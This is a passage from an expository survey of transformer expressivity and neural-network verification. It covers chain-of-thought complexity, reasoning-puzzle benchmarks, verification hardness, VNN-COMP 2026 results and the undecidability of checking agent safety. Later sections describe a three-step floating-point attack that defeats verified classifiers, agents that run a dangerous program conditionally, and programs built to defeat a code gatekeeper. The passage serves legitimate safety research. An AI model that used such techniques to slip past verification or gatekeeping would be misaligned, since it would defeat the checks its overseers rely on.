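Writing down intermediate results overcomes this limit. In each pass, the network reads the latest order of the cups and the next instruction, looks up the result and writes it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero, because the next pass can use all the layers again. A list of 1,000 instructions takes about 1,000 passes.

They tested this by training small transformers on newly generated lists of permutations. They trained one group to give the answer directly and a second to write the order after each instruction. To check whether the written steps helped only by providing more information during training, they trained a third group to predict the same intermediate orders at earlier positions, without being able to read them back. Only the networks that wrote their steps learned the task well. The others mostly reached about 20% accuracy,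 the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

Other tasks followed the same pattern. With addition modulo 7, shallow networks that received the intermediate results in training did well at moderate lengths even without writing anything, as expected for a task with a shortcut. Another task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime each time. Starting from 3 with the prime 101, the sequence is 3, 9, 81, 97, 16. A single-layer network could learn this if it wrote each result, while networks that answered directly had great difficulty. The version tested does not quite meet the conditions under which repeated squaring is believed to have no shortcut. These experiments trained separate networks for each length, so they provide evidence about depth and written steps, but not about whether a network trained on short lists can handle longer ones.

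### How much each additional step is worth

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering.

| Written tokens, for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | Parity |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only problems in $\mathsf{L}$ | No known problem that needs these tokens |
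| Proportional to $n$ | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, and possibly more | Composing permutations |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Additional problems | Finding routes through one-way streets |
| Any polynomial | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$ | Systems of linear equations |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because so few texts of that length are possible. With a vocabulary of two tokens, $\log_2 n$ written tokens allow only $n$ different texts, and with a larger vocabulary the number is still polynomial in $n$. Li and colleagues show that a circuit can try all of these texts at once and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. Under their assumptions about rounding, such a transformer therefore stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, a tighter limit than $\mathsf{L}$.

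The result for polynomially many tokens rests on simulations in both directions. As in the construction by Pérez and colleagues, a transformer needs about $t$ tokens to imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can calculate $t$ tokens in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps, because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gives

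$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(t^2 + n^2),$$

where $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ those that a transformer can solve with about $t$ written tokens. If $t$ is a polynomial, so is $t^2 + n^2$, and the two sides coincide.

The transformer in the first simulation has average-hard attention, logarithmic precision and two small changes to the standard design. Attention at each position excludes that position, and each layer can select part of its input before rescaling it. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large network is likely to be impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of $n^3$ tokens would require a billion passes.

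Li and colleagues proved a related result for networks with fixed precision. Such a network can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, one for each gate's output. These networks can even solve problems outside $\mathsf{P}$, but only because the result allows a different network for each input length.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, show that the benefit of more steps never runs out. For any reasonable step count $r(n)$ that is at least $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, they prove that

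$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

For example, some problems are solvable with $n^{2.02}$ written tokens but not with $n^2$. This theorem does not depend on an unproved conjecture, because it builds on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which states that Turing machines can solve more problems with substantially more time. A crude version follows quickly from the simulations above. If transformers could solve no more problems in $t^9$ steps than in $t$, then Turing machines could solve no more in $t^9$ steps than in $t^3$, which would contradict the time hierarchy theorem.

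Le and colleagues extend the result from the ninth power to arbitrarily small increases in the exponent by lengthening the inputs with meaningless symbols. The same computation then takes fewer steps relative to the length of its input. They use this to show that if one small increase in the exponent didn't let transformers compute anything more, the next increase wouldn't either, and so on up to the ninth power. Since the ninth power does let them compute more, every small increase must too. The theorem covers only step counts of at least $n$, so it doesn't settle whether a transformer that writes $n$ tokens can do more than one that writes none.

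### Blank tokens, repeated layers and deeper networks

Written steps are slow because the model must produce them one at a time. Researchers have looked for ways to add computation while keeping more of the work parallel.

The simplest is padding, which appends blank tokens to the input. The blanks are fixed in advance, so the software can process them all in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with polynomially many blanks solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The blanks provide room for more parallel work. For example, to check whether an input of 100 tokens contains three positions with some relation to each other, the network can use a million blanks, one for each way of choosing them. But the number of layers stays the same, and the network stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. This fits an experiment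 from 2022 that Li and colleagues cite, in which a model told to write only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately.

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which increases its depth without adding parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the block runs about $(\log n)^d$ times on an input of $n$ tokens, with enough padding, the network solves exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^d$, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of that depth. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so the block runs on the order of 20 times for $d = 1$ and 400 times for $d = 2$. Together, these classes form $\mathsf{NC}$, the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. If $\mathsf{NC}$ is smaller than $\mathsf{P}$, as researchers expect, some problems in $\mathsf{P}$ still need a long chain of thought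 or something equally sequential.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) compared padded transformers with softmax and hard attention and with different widths. As long as each position has enough bits to encode its index, only the number of layers and the precision affected which problems the networks could solve. With a fixed number of layers, fixed precision gives $\mathsf{AC}^0$ and growing precision gives $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

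Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a looped transformer whose depth grows like $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, can simulate any finite automaton by merging neighbouring steps in rounds. It can therefore compose permutations. It can also determine whether two points in a graph are connected. A fixed-depth network would need more than polynomial width to do the same, assuming the usual conjectures. In their experiments, the depth networks needed to learn such tasks grew with input length much as the theory predicts.

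The same idea shows that a fixed network can handle inputs up to some length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to imitate an automaton on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on strings of up to 440,000. These figures imply four more layers for each doubling of the length. The network in their theorem uses eight layers per doubling and nine more at the end, which would limit 80 layers to 256 symbols. Either way, the maximum length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so these constants strongly affect whether the limit matters in practice.

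### The argument from fixed computation per token

Several critics of language models have drawn broader conclusions from the limit on computation per token. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models' reasoning is primitive. He pointed out that a model spends the same computation on each token, whether the question is easy, difficult or impossible to answer.

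The premise is nearly right, except that the amount of computation in the attention step grows with the length of the text. But a Turing machine also does a fixed amount of work in each step, and it can solve every computable problem because it may take as many steps as it needs. A limit on computation per token restricts what a model can compute only if the number of tokens is also limited. LeCun's argument therefore applies fully to a model that must answer yes or no at once, but much less to a reasoning model, which can write a few hundred tokens for an easy question and tens of thousands for a hard one. The reasoning model still has to learn to write useful steps and to recognise when it needs more of them.

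Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, made a similar observation in his 2023 essay *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* He stressed that the network has no loops within a pass, and that some processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find the result is to carry out every step. He also described two ways around much of this limit. Generating text forms an outer loop, and a model can hand long calculations to ordinary software. That software runs for as many steps as the calculation takes, while the model only has to write the right request and read the result.

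Vishal Sikka and Varin Sikka turned the argument into a count of operations in *Hallucination Stations* (2025). A pass over $N$ tokens takes time roughly proportional to $N^2$, so they conclude that a language model cannot correctly carry out or check tasks that take longer. For a single pass, this is sound if every possible method for the task, not just the usual one, needs more operations than the pass contains. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. The matrices contain $2n^2$ numbers, so with one token per number, an attention step compares about $4n^4$ pairs, which is more than $n^3$. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can also multiply matrices, so neither the amount of work nor the depth rules out this task.

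Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because the models' token budgets are too small for many complex tasks. That is a reasonable concern about particular budgets, but it implies that the limit depends on the number of tokens, not on the computation in one pass. Their point about checking holds only for some tasks. To check that a delivery route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, a model has to add up the distances, which a fixed number of layers can do. To check that no shorter route exists, it has to rule out an enormous number of alternatives. As far as anyone knows, this takes exponential time in the worst case on any computer, so the difficulty is not specific to transformers.

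### Puzzles with more and more steps

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how reasoning models cope as solutions get longer. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The researchers compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and used simulators to check every move.

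On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test itself caused some of these failures. Another puzzle asks the player to ferry pairs of people across a river, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so no model could have passed. Long lists of moves can also exceed the output limit. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

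The output limit explains only part of the result. At ten tokens per move, 15 disks need over 300,000 tokens, above the limit of 64,000, but 10 disks need only about 10,000, so failures at 10 disks must have another cause, such as accumulated errors. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, it has a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake. The theorems about depth don't explain these failures either, because each move requires very little computation once the model has written down the positions of the disks.

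Later work supports the explanation from accumulated errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering, solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave it the rule for choosing a move. Several separate calls voted on each move, each given only the information needed for that move, and the system completed the whole sequence without an error. The researchers supplied both the rule and the division into steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find such a strategy or organise such a long task alone.

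## Can every property of a fixed network be checked?

Suppose a network has finitely many possible inputs and always gives the same output for the same input. A program can then decide any property that we can test on a single input and its output. It runs the network on each input, tests the result, and stops at the first failure or when no inputs are left. Every forward pass halts, so the whole check halts too. Melo and colleagues' search through $2^L$ inputs is an example. A property that compares two inputs, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output", needs a search through all pairs of inputs, which is also finite.

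### Trying every input

The cost depends on how many inputs there are. A 28 by 28 image with 8-bit pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has

$$256^{784} = 2^{6272} \approx 10^{1888}$$

possible values. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{5000}$.

Even a network with very few inputs can have too many input combinations to check one by one. ACAS Xu is a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks take only five numbers as input, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on an annual contest for verification software. Five 32-bit numbers have about $10^{48}$ combinations. At $10^{18}$ checks per second, trying them all would take about three trillion times the age of the universe.

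Exhaustive checking is practical for narrow questions. If an attacker may change one pixel of a given 28 by 28 image to any other value, there are 784 × 255 = 199,920 altered images, and a small network can process them all quickly. But if every pixel may go up or down by one level, there are about $3^{784}$, or $10^{374}$, images, too many to check one by one.

### Splitting on ReLUs

A verifier reasons about many inputs at once instead of checking them one by one. It takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. It then searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the first condition but whose output violates the second. A verifier is sound if its answers are always right, and complete if it always finishes with an answer.

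Many verifiers rely on the shape of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the activation function $\max(0, x)$. A ReLU is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network becomes a linear formula, and a set of linear inequalities describes the inputs that produce that pattern. Linear programming, a standard method for such systems, can determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them. A network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive units, so at most $2^n$ linear programs are enough to check a property over infinitely many real inputs.

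Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, patterns. Checking them all would be even more work than trying every input. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced an algorithm that avoids most of this work. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs them. It considers the active and inactive cases separately only when the repairs don't resolve the inconsistency, so separating them is often unnecessary. The method could verify networks ten times larger than earlier tools could handle.

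### Bounding the outputs over a region

Another approach calculates limits on what the network can output over a whole region. The three-unit network from the discussion of forward passes provides a small example:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that $y$ is at most 1. This is true, because $y$ is the distance between the inputs. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for $h_2$, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This proves, for example, that $y$ never reaches 3, but it doesn't prove that $y$ is at most 1, because the calculation ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot both be large.

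Dividing the region into four boxes solves the problem.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ | 0 to 1 |
| ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ | 0 to 1 |

Splitting on the first ReLU also proves that $y \le 1$. If it is active, then $x_1 \ge x_2$, so $h_2 = 0$ and $y = h_1 \le 1$. If it is inactive, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = h_2 \le 1$.

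A more refined method uses formulas instead of numbers as limits. For $d = x_1 - x_2$ between −1 and 1, the graph of $\max(0, d)$ never rises above the line $(d+1)/2$, so $h_1 \le (d+1)/2$. Similarly, $h_2 \le (1-d)/2$. When we add the two limits, $d$ cancels and leaves $y \le 1$, without any splitting.

For larger networks, such limits are usually too loose at first. A branch-and-bound verifier calculates limits for the whole region, and if they don't prove the property, it splits the region or a ReLU and calculates tighter limits for each part. A verifier that stops instead of splitting is fast but incomplete. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that loose limits can lead to silly failures but that the approach works well in practice.

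### NP-completeness for ReLU networks

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof. One half has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the short proof, but they didn't show that it can be short, and a real number may have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, which takes one bit per unit and can be checked with a linear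 program. Their argument also implies that if a counterexample exists, there is one with reasonably few digits.

The other half shows that a fast verifier could solve logic puzzles that are known to be NP-complete. Such a puzzle lists conditions like "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" and asks for truth values that satisfy them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can test this condition by computing

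$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - (1 - c)),$$

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. But the network's inputs are real numbers, and $a = b = 1/3$, $c = 2/3$ also gives 1. The construction therefore needs extra units that rule out everything except 0 and 1. For instance, two ReLUs can compute $|a - 1/2|$, which equals 1/2 only when $a$ is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues' original version of this step was faulty, and Sälzer and Lange repaired it.

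Making the network simpler doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange's earlier conference paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. It also remains NP-complete if the weights can take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs does help, because it also limits the number of patterns.

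NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't determine how long a verifier will take on a particular network. Networks that encode logic puzzles may be quite unlike trained ones.

### Quantised networks

To save memory and time, engineers often quantise a network, storing each of its numbers in only a few bits, such as 8. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a program can solve with polynomial memory. Most researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than any in NP.

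The theorem depends on two generous assumptions. First, the property may apply logical operations to all the bits of a number at once. Second, the problem statement gives the number of bits in binary, so 21 binary digits are enough to specify a number about a million bits long. The proof uses such numbers to store entire truth tables. With 20 "for all" variables, each table has $2^{20}$ entries, and a single unit of the network has to hold all of them.

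With 8-bit numbers, the problem is still in NP, because any counterexample is short and we can check it by running the network. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the quantised networks in use belong to a harder class than ReLU networks. Henzinger and colleagues point out that their language for properties is more expressive than most applications need.

Rounding also makes networks harder to check in practice. It turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase with up to 256 steps for 8-bit values, and linear programming works poorly on staircases. Henzinger and colleagues tested an improved method on a digit recogniser with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers. The method settled all 99 cases with the smallest permitted change to each pixel, but only 56% of cases when the permitted change was four times as large.

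### Exact arithmetic with exponentials

Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid $e^x/(e^x + 1)$, use exponentials. If we assume exact real arithmetic, nobody knows whether any program can verify all networks that use such functions.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this question to one that the logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s. Tarski had shown that a program can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether the same holds when statements may also use the exponential function. The problem is still open, although Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that the answer is yes if a well-known conjecture in number theory is true.

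A positive answer would mean that an algorithm can verify networks with sigmoids, because we can write such a network as a statement of Tarski's kind. Isac and colleagues also prove the converse, that a complete verifier would solve Tarski's problem, but only if the verifier handles networks with an uncommon activation function called NLReLU, $\ln(\max(0, x) + 1)$. Tarski's statements can multiply two variables, whereas a network layer only multiplies variables by fixed weights. Logarithms let a network multiply variables by adding, since $\ln a + \ln b = \ln(ab)$, and NLReLU helps to supply the logarithms. The converse remains unproved for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

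The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. If we accept a small fixed error in the network's output, the problem becomes NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. If the network runs in floating-point arithmetic on finitely many inputs, we can decide the problem by checking every input, whatever the answer to Tarski's question.

### Transformers that read texts of any length

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and give a single verdict, such as "spam". They ask whether there is a text that a given encoder accepts, meaning that its verdict is 1. Many verification tasks have this form. For example, to verify that an encoder accepts only texts in which a value follows every key, we check whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule.

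They prove that no program can answer this for all encoders of an idealised type with hard attention, even if the precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which neighbouring tiles must match. An encoder can read a text that lists the tiles of a proposed solution and check in one pass whether they match. A program that could answer the question for all such encoders could therefore determine which puzzles have solutions, and no program can do that for all puzzles.

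Each of these encoders halts on every text. The problem is undecidable because it covers infinitely many texts and requires one method for all encoders.

Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable. If we measure difficulty relative to the limit itself, the problem is NP-complete, because a text of, say, 1,000 tokens is a short proof that we can check with one forward pass. If we measure difficulty relative to the number of digits needed to write the limit, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because 50 binary digits can specify a limit of a quadrillion tokens. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proofs may be exponentially long.

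Fixed precision also makes the problem decidable, even for texts of unlimited length, because positional encodings eventually repeat and attention can make only limited distinctions. But Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is then NEXPTIME-hard, at least if the encoder may use any positional encoding. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only a conjecture.

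| Network | Arithmetic | Inputs | Difficulty of finding a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Exact | A region of real numbers | NP-complete |
| Quantised, with bitwise properties | Fixed point, with possibly enormous bit-widths | All | PSPACE-hard |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU | Exact | A region of real numbers | Decidable if and only if Tarski's problem is |
| Idealised transformer encoder | Exact or logarithmic precision | Texts of any length | Undecidable |
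| Idealised transformer encoder | Exact or logarithmic precision | Texts of at most $n$ tokens | NP-complete relative to $n$ |
| Transformer encoder | Fixed precision | Texts of any length | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

### Proofs for exact numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact. In the earlier example with 16-bit floats, $(2048 + 1) + 1$ gave 2048. A verifier using exact arithmetic would calculate 2050 and could prove that the output is always above 2049, but the deployed network would output 2048.

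Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit such errors in image classifiers. They used a complete verifier, MIPVerify, to establish that no small change to an image would alter the network's answer. They then looked for a small change that did, in three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just confirms that the answer is stable.
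2. Among the permitted changes to this image, find the one that brings the network closest to a different answer.
3. Repeatedly add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, staying within the permitted range, until rounding errors tip the network over to the different answer.

They found such images for several of the ways PyTorch, a widely used program library, computes the same layer on ordinary processors and GPUs. Each implementation rounds differently, so each needed its own images. The attack relied on specially darkened images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered photographs from a test set. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is also about the difficulty of verifying networks as deployed.

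A verifier can close the gap by calculating limits that allow for every rounding error. Jia and Rinard note that some tools do this for straightforward sums, but that faster methods of computing a layer would need further work. Quantised networks avoid part of the problem because they add whole numbers exactly, so the order of addition makes no difference as long as nothing overflows. Exhaustive checking has no such gap if it runs the deployed software itself. Without batch invariance, though, it would also have to cover every way other users' requests can change the rounding.

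Rounding even makes it hard to judge a contest between verifiers. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated conditions, so in principle the judges could have had to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to meet its condition exactly and ran the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output missed its target by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earned points but did not count as evidence against a tool that had proved the property. They acknowledge that in borderline cases the result still depends on the software that runs the network.

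### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Eight teams entered the competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines limits written as linear formulas with branch and bound, and runs on a GPU. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates limits but never splits a problem into parts, still settled 1,551.

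We can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but confirming that none exists is much harder. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that another program can check, so a wrong "proof" is detected only if the correct answer is known in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. Some test cases therefore contain hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are likely to miss.

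The networks varied enormously in size.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a small drone | 275 | The controller is stable |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the same label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to an image don't alter its label |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same |
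| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The 94% success rate applies only to this selection. The organisers limited the total time for each group of cases, and contributors simplified some networks to make them manageable. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. However, several image benchmarks left out the easiest cases.

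Another benchmark gives a better idea of how much computation verification takes. Its contributor trained six image classifiers to resist small changes to the images, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each. After 1,000 seconds per image, 5% of cases were still undecided. One of the networks classified 83.5% of images correctly, but the verifier could confirm a correct and stable answer for only 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

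Language models are far larger. Llama-3.1-70B has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, or 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their newest models. Verification time also depends on how large a region of inputs the property covers and how loose the calculated limits are. No proof in the competition comes close to covering all the prompts a large language model might receive.

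For larger networks, some tools provide only a guarantee that holds with high probability, and the simplest way to get one is random testing. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one input in 1,000 fails, provided that future inputs come from the same source. This guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare inputs that fail.

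### Deciding a property and defining "safe"

A verifier checks only the property someone has written down. Stability under small changes to an image is easy to state, but it doesn't make a network accurate, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable.

In some cases the definition relies on a neural network. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns a network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. The property to be checked is that the distance in the picture matches the request. No formula gives the distance to a vehicle in a picture, so the contributors attached a second network that estimates it. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but they could agree on a picture that a person would judge to be wrong.

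The sentence classifier shows how much a proof can leave out. One version has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. For each question of this kind, the contributors generated variants with the same meaning, converted them, and took the smallest box containing all the results. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. But a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that converts the sentences or the chatbot's reply.

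Checking that a general-purpose language model "never gives dangerous medical advice" requires a judge that accepts or rejects each reply, as in Melo and colleagues' proposal. If the judge is fixed, the number of prompts is finite, and the replies are reproducible and limited in length, then checking every prompt would in principle show whether the judge ever rejects a reply. Any mistakes in the judge would carry over into the guarantee. The judge must also halt on every reply. A judge that searches for forbidden phrases or runs a second neural network can do this, but no judge can if it has to determine whether an arbitrary program in the reply will ever stop.

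## When does undecidability return?

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs. A forward pass always halts within a known time, so the theorem doesn't prevent a program from checking it on finitely many inputs, however much computation that takes. But the theorem applies again when a system has unlimited memory, when someone runs its output as a program, or when one method has to check every possible system.

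### Programs with a known time limit

Suppose a program tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and deletes a file if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. Pérez-Acle (2026) uses a similar program in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* to show how hard it can be to certify that code is safe before it runs. Tests of up to a million steps found no violation, but they can't rule out a later one.

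If the computer always stops the program after a million steps, the question becomes easy to answer. We run the program for a million steps on a copy of the file and see what happens.

A known time limit also blocks the proof of Rice's theorem. The proof builds a new program that begins by running an arbitrary program $a$. If $a$ runs forever, so does the new program. A checker for a class of programs that all halt within a known time therefore never has to handle it. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that for programs with at most $T$ steps and $N$ states, exhaustive enumeration decides the kind of property Rice's theorem covers. Bounded model checking, an established method of testing software and chip designs, relies on this.

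A time limit on each run does not make every question about a program decidable if the program accepts infinitely many inputs. Let $b$ be a program that receives a number $n$, runs a program $a$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $a$ has halted by then and 0 otherwise. $b$ always stops after roughly $n$ steps. But $b$ returns 0 for every $n$ exactly when $a$ never halts, so a checker that could determine whether any such program always returns 0 would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

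Even with a fixed limit, checking can take almost as long as running the program. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer in a small fraction of the time limit $T$. We could write a program that gives its own code to the checker, performs the forbidden action if the answer is "safe", and otherwise stops. The program would finish within $T$ steps, and the checker's answer would be wrong either way. Pérez-Acle makes this argument precise and concludes that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs.

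Rice's theorem may not apply to a restricted class of programs. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence relative to a set of tasks and a budget that limits computation, memory and time. Majumdar uses Rice-style arguments to conclude that no computable procedure can certify all the agents that meet this definition and only those. But Rice's theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion for agents that stay within the budget, because its proof uses an agent that first runs an arbitrary program, which could exceed the budget. If the budget is a fixed number of steps, a deterministic agent can read only a limited amount of input and has finitely many possible behaviours. A finite table of the qualifying behaviours therefore exists, though it may be hard to find.

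### Agents with tools and programs as output

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show how undecidability returns when a model that always halts can use a general-purpose computer. Their agent does the following:

1. It asks the computer to run a program $p$ on the user's input $x$.
2. If $p$ returns a result, it asks the computer to run a dangerous program $q$.
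3. It stops.

A tiny lookup table could make these choices. The agent runs $q$ exactly when $p$ halts on $x$, so if $p$ is a universal machine, no algorithm can determine for every $x$ whether the agent will run $q$. The undecidability comes entirely from the tool. If the computer stops every tool call after a fixed time, we can find the answer by running $p$ for that long. Franco and Gershenson state that with limits on context, values and running time, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete.

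Their definition of danger creates a further problem because it covers every program that computes the same function as a known dangerous one, however different the code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it fits this definition.

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit but needs finite evidence for each verdict. Whether such evidence always exists depends on the rule it enforces.

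| Rule | Every violation has finite evidence? | Every case of compliance has finite evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A record of a run can prove that a program broke the first rule by performing a forbidden action, but a record without such an action doesn't show what the program will do next. For the second rule, two reports that differ in some word prove a leak, but if one report is only shorter than the other, the program may still publish the rest. For the third, a missing answer may still arrive, and a program that has given a thousand answers may not give the next one.

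These are worst-case results. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction came from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper and was not typical.

### Deciding whether a program will cause harm

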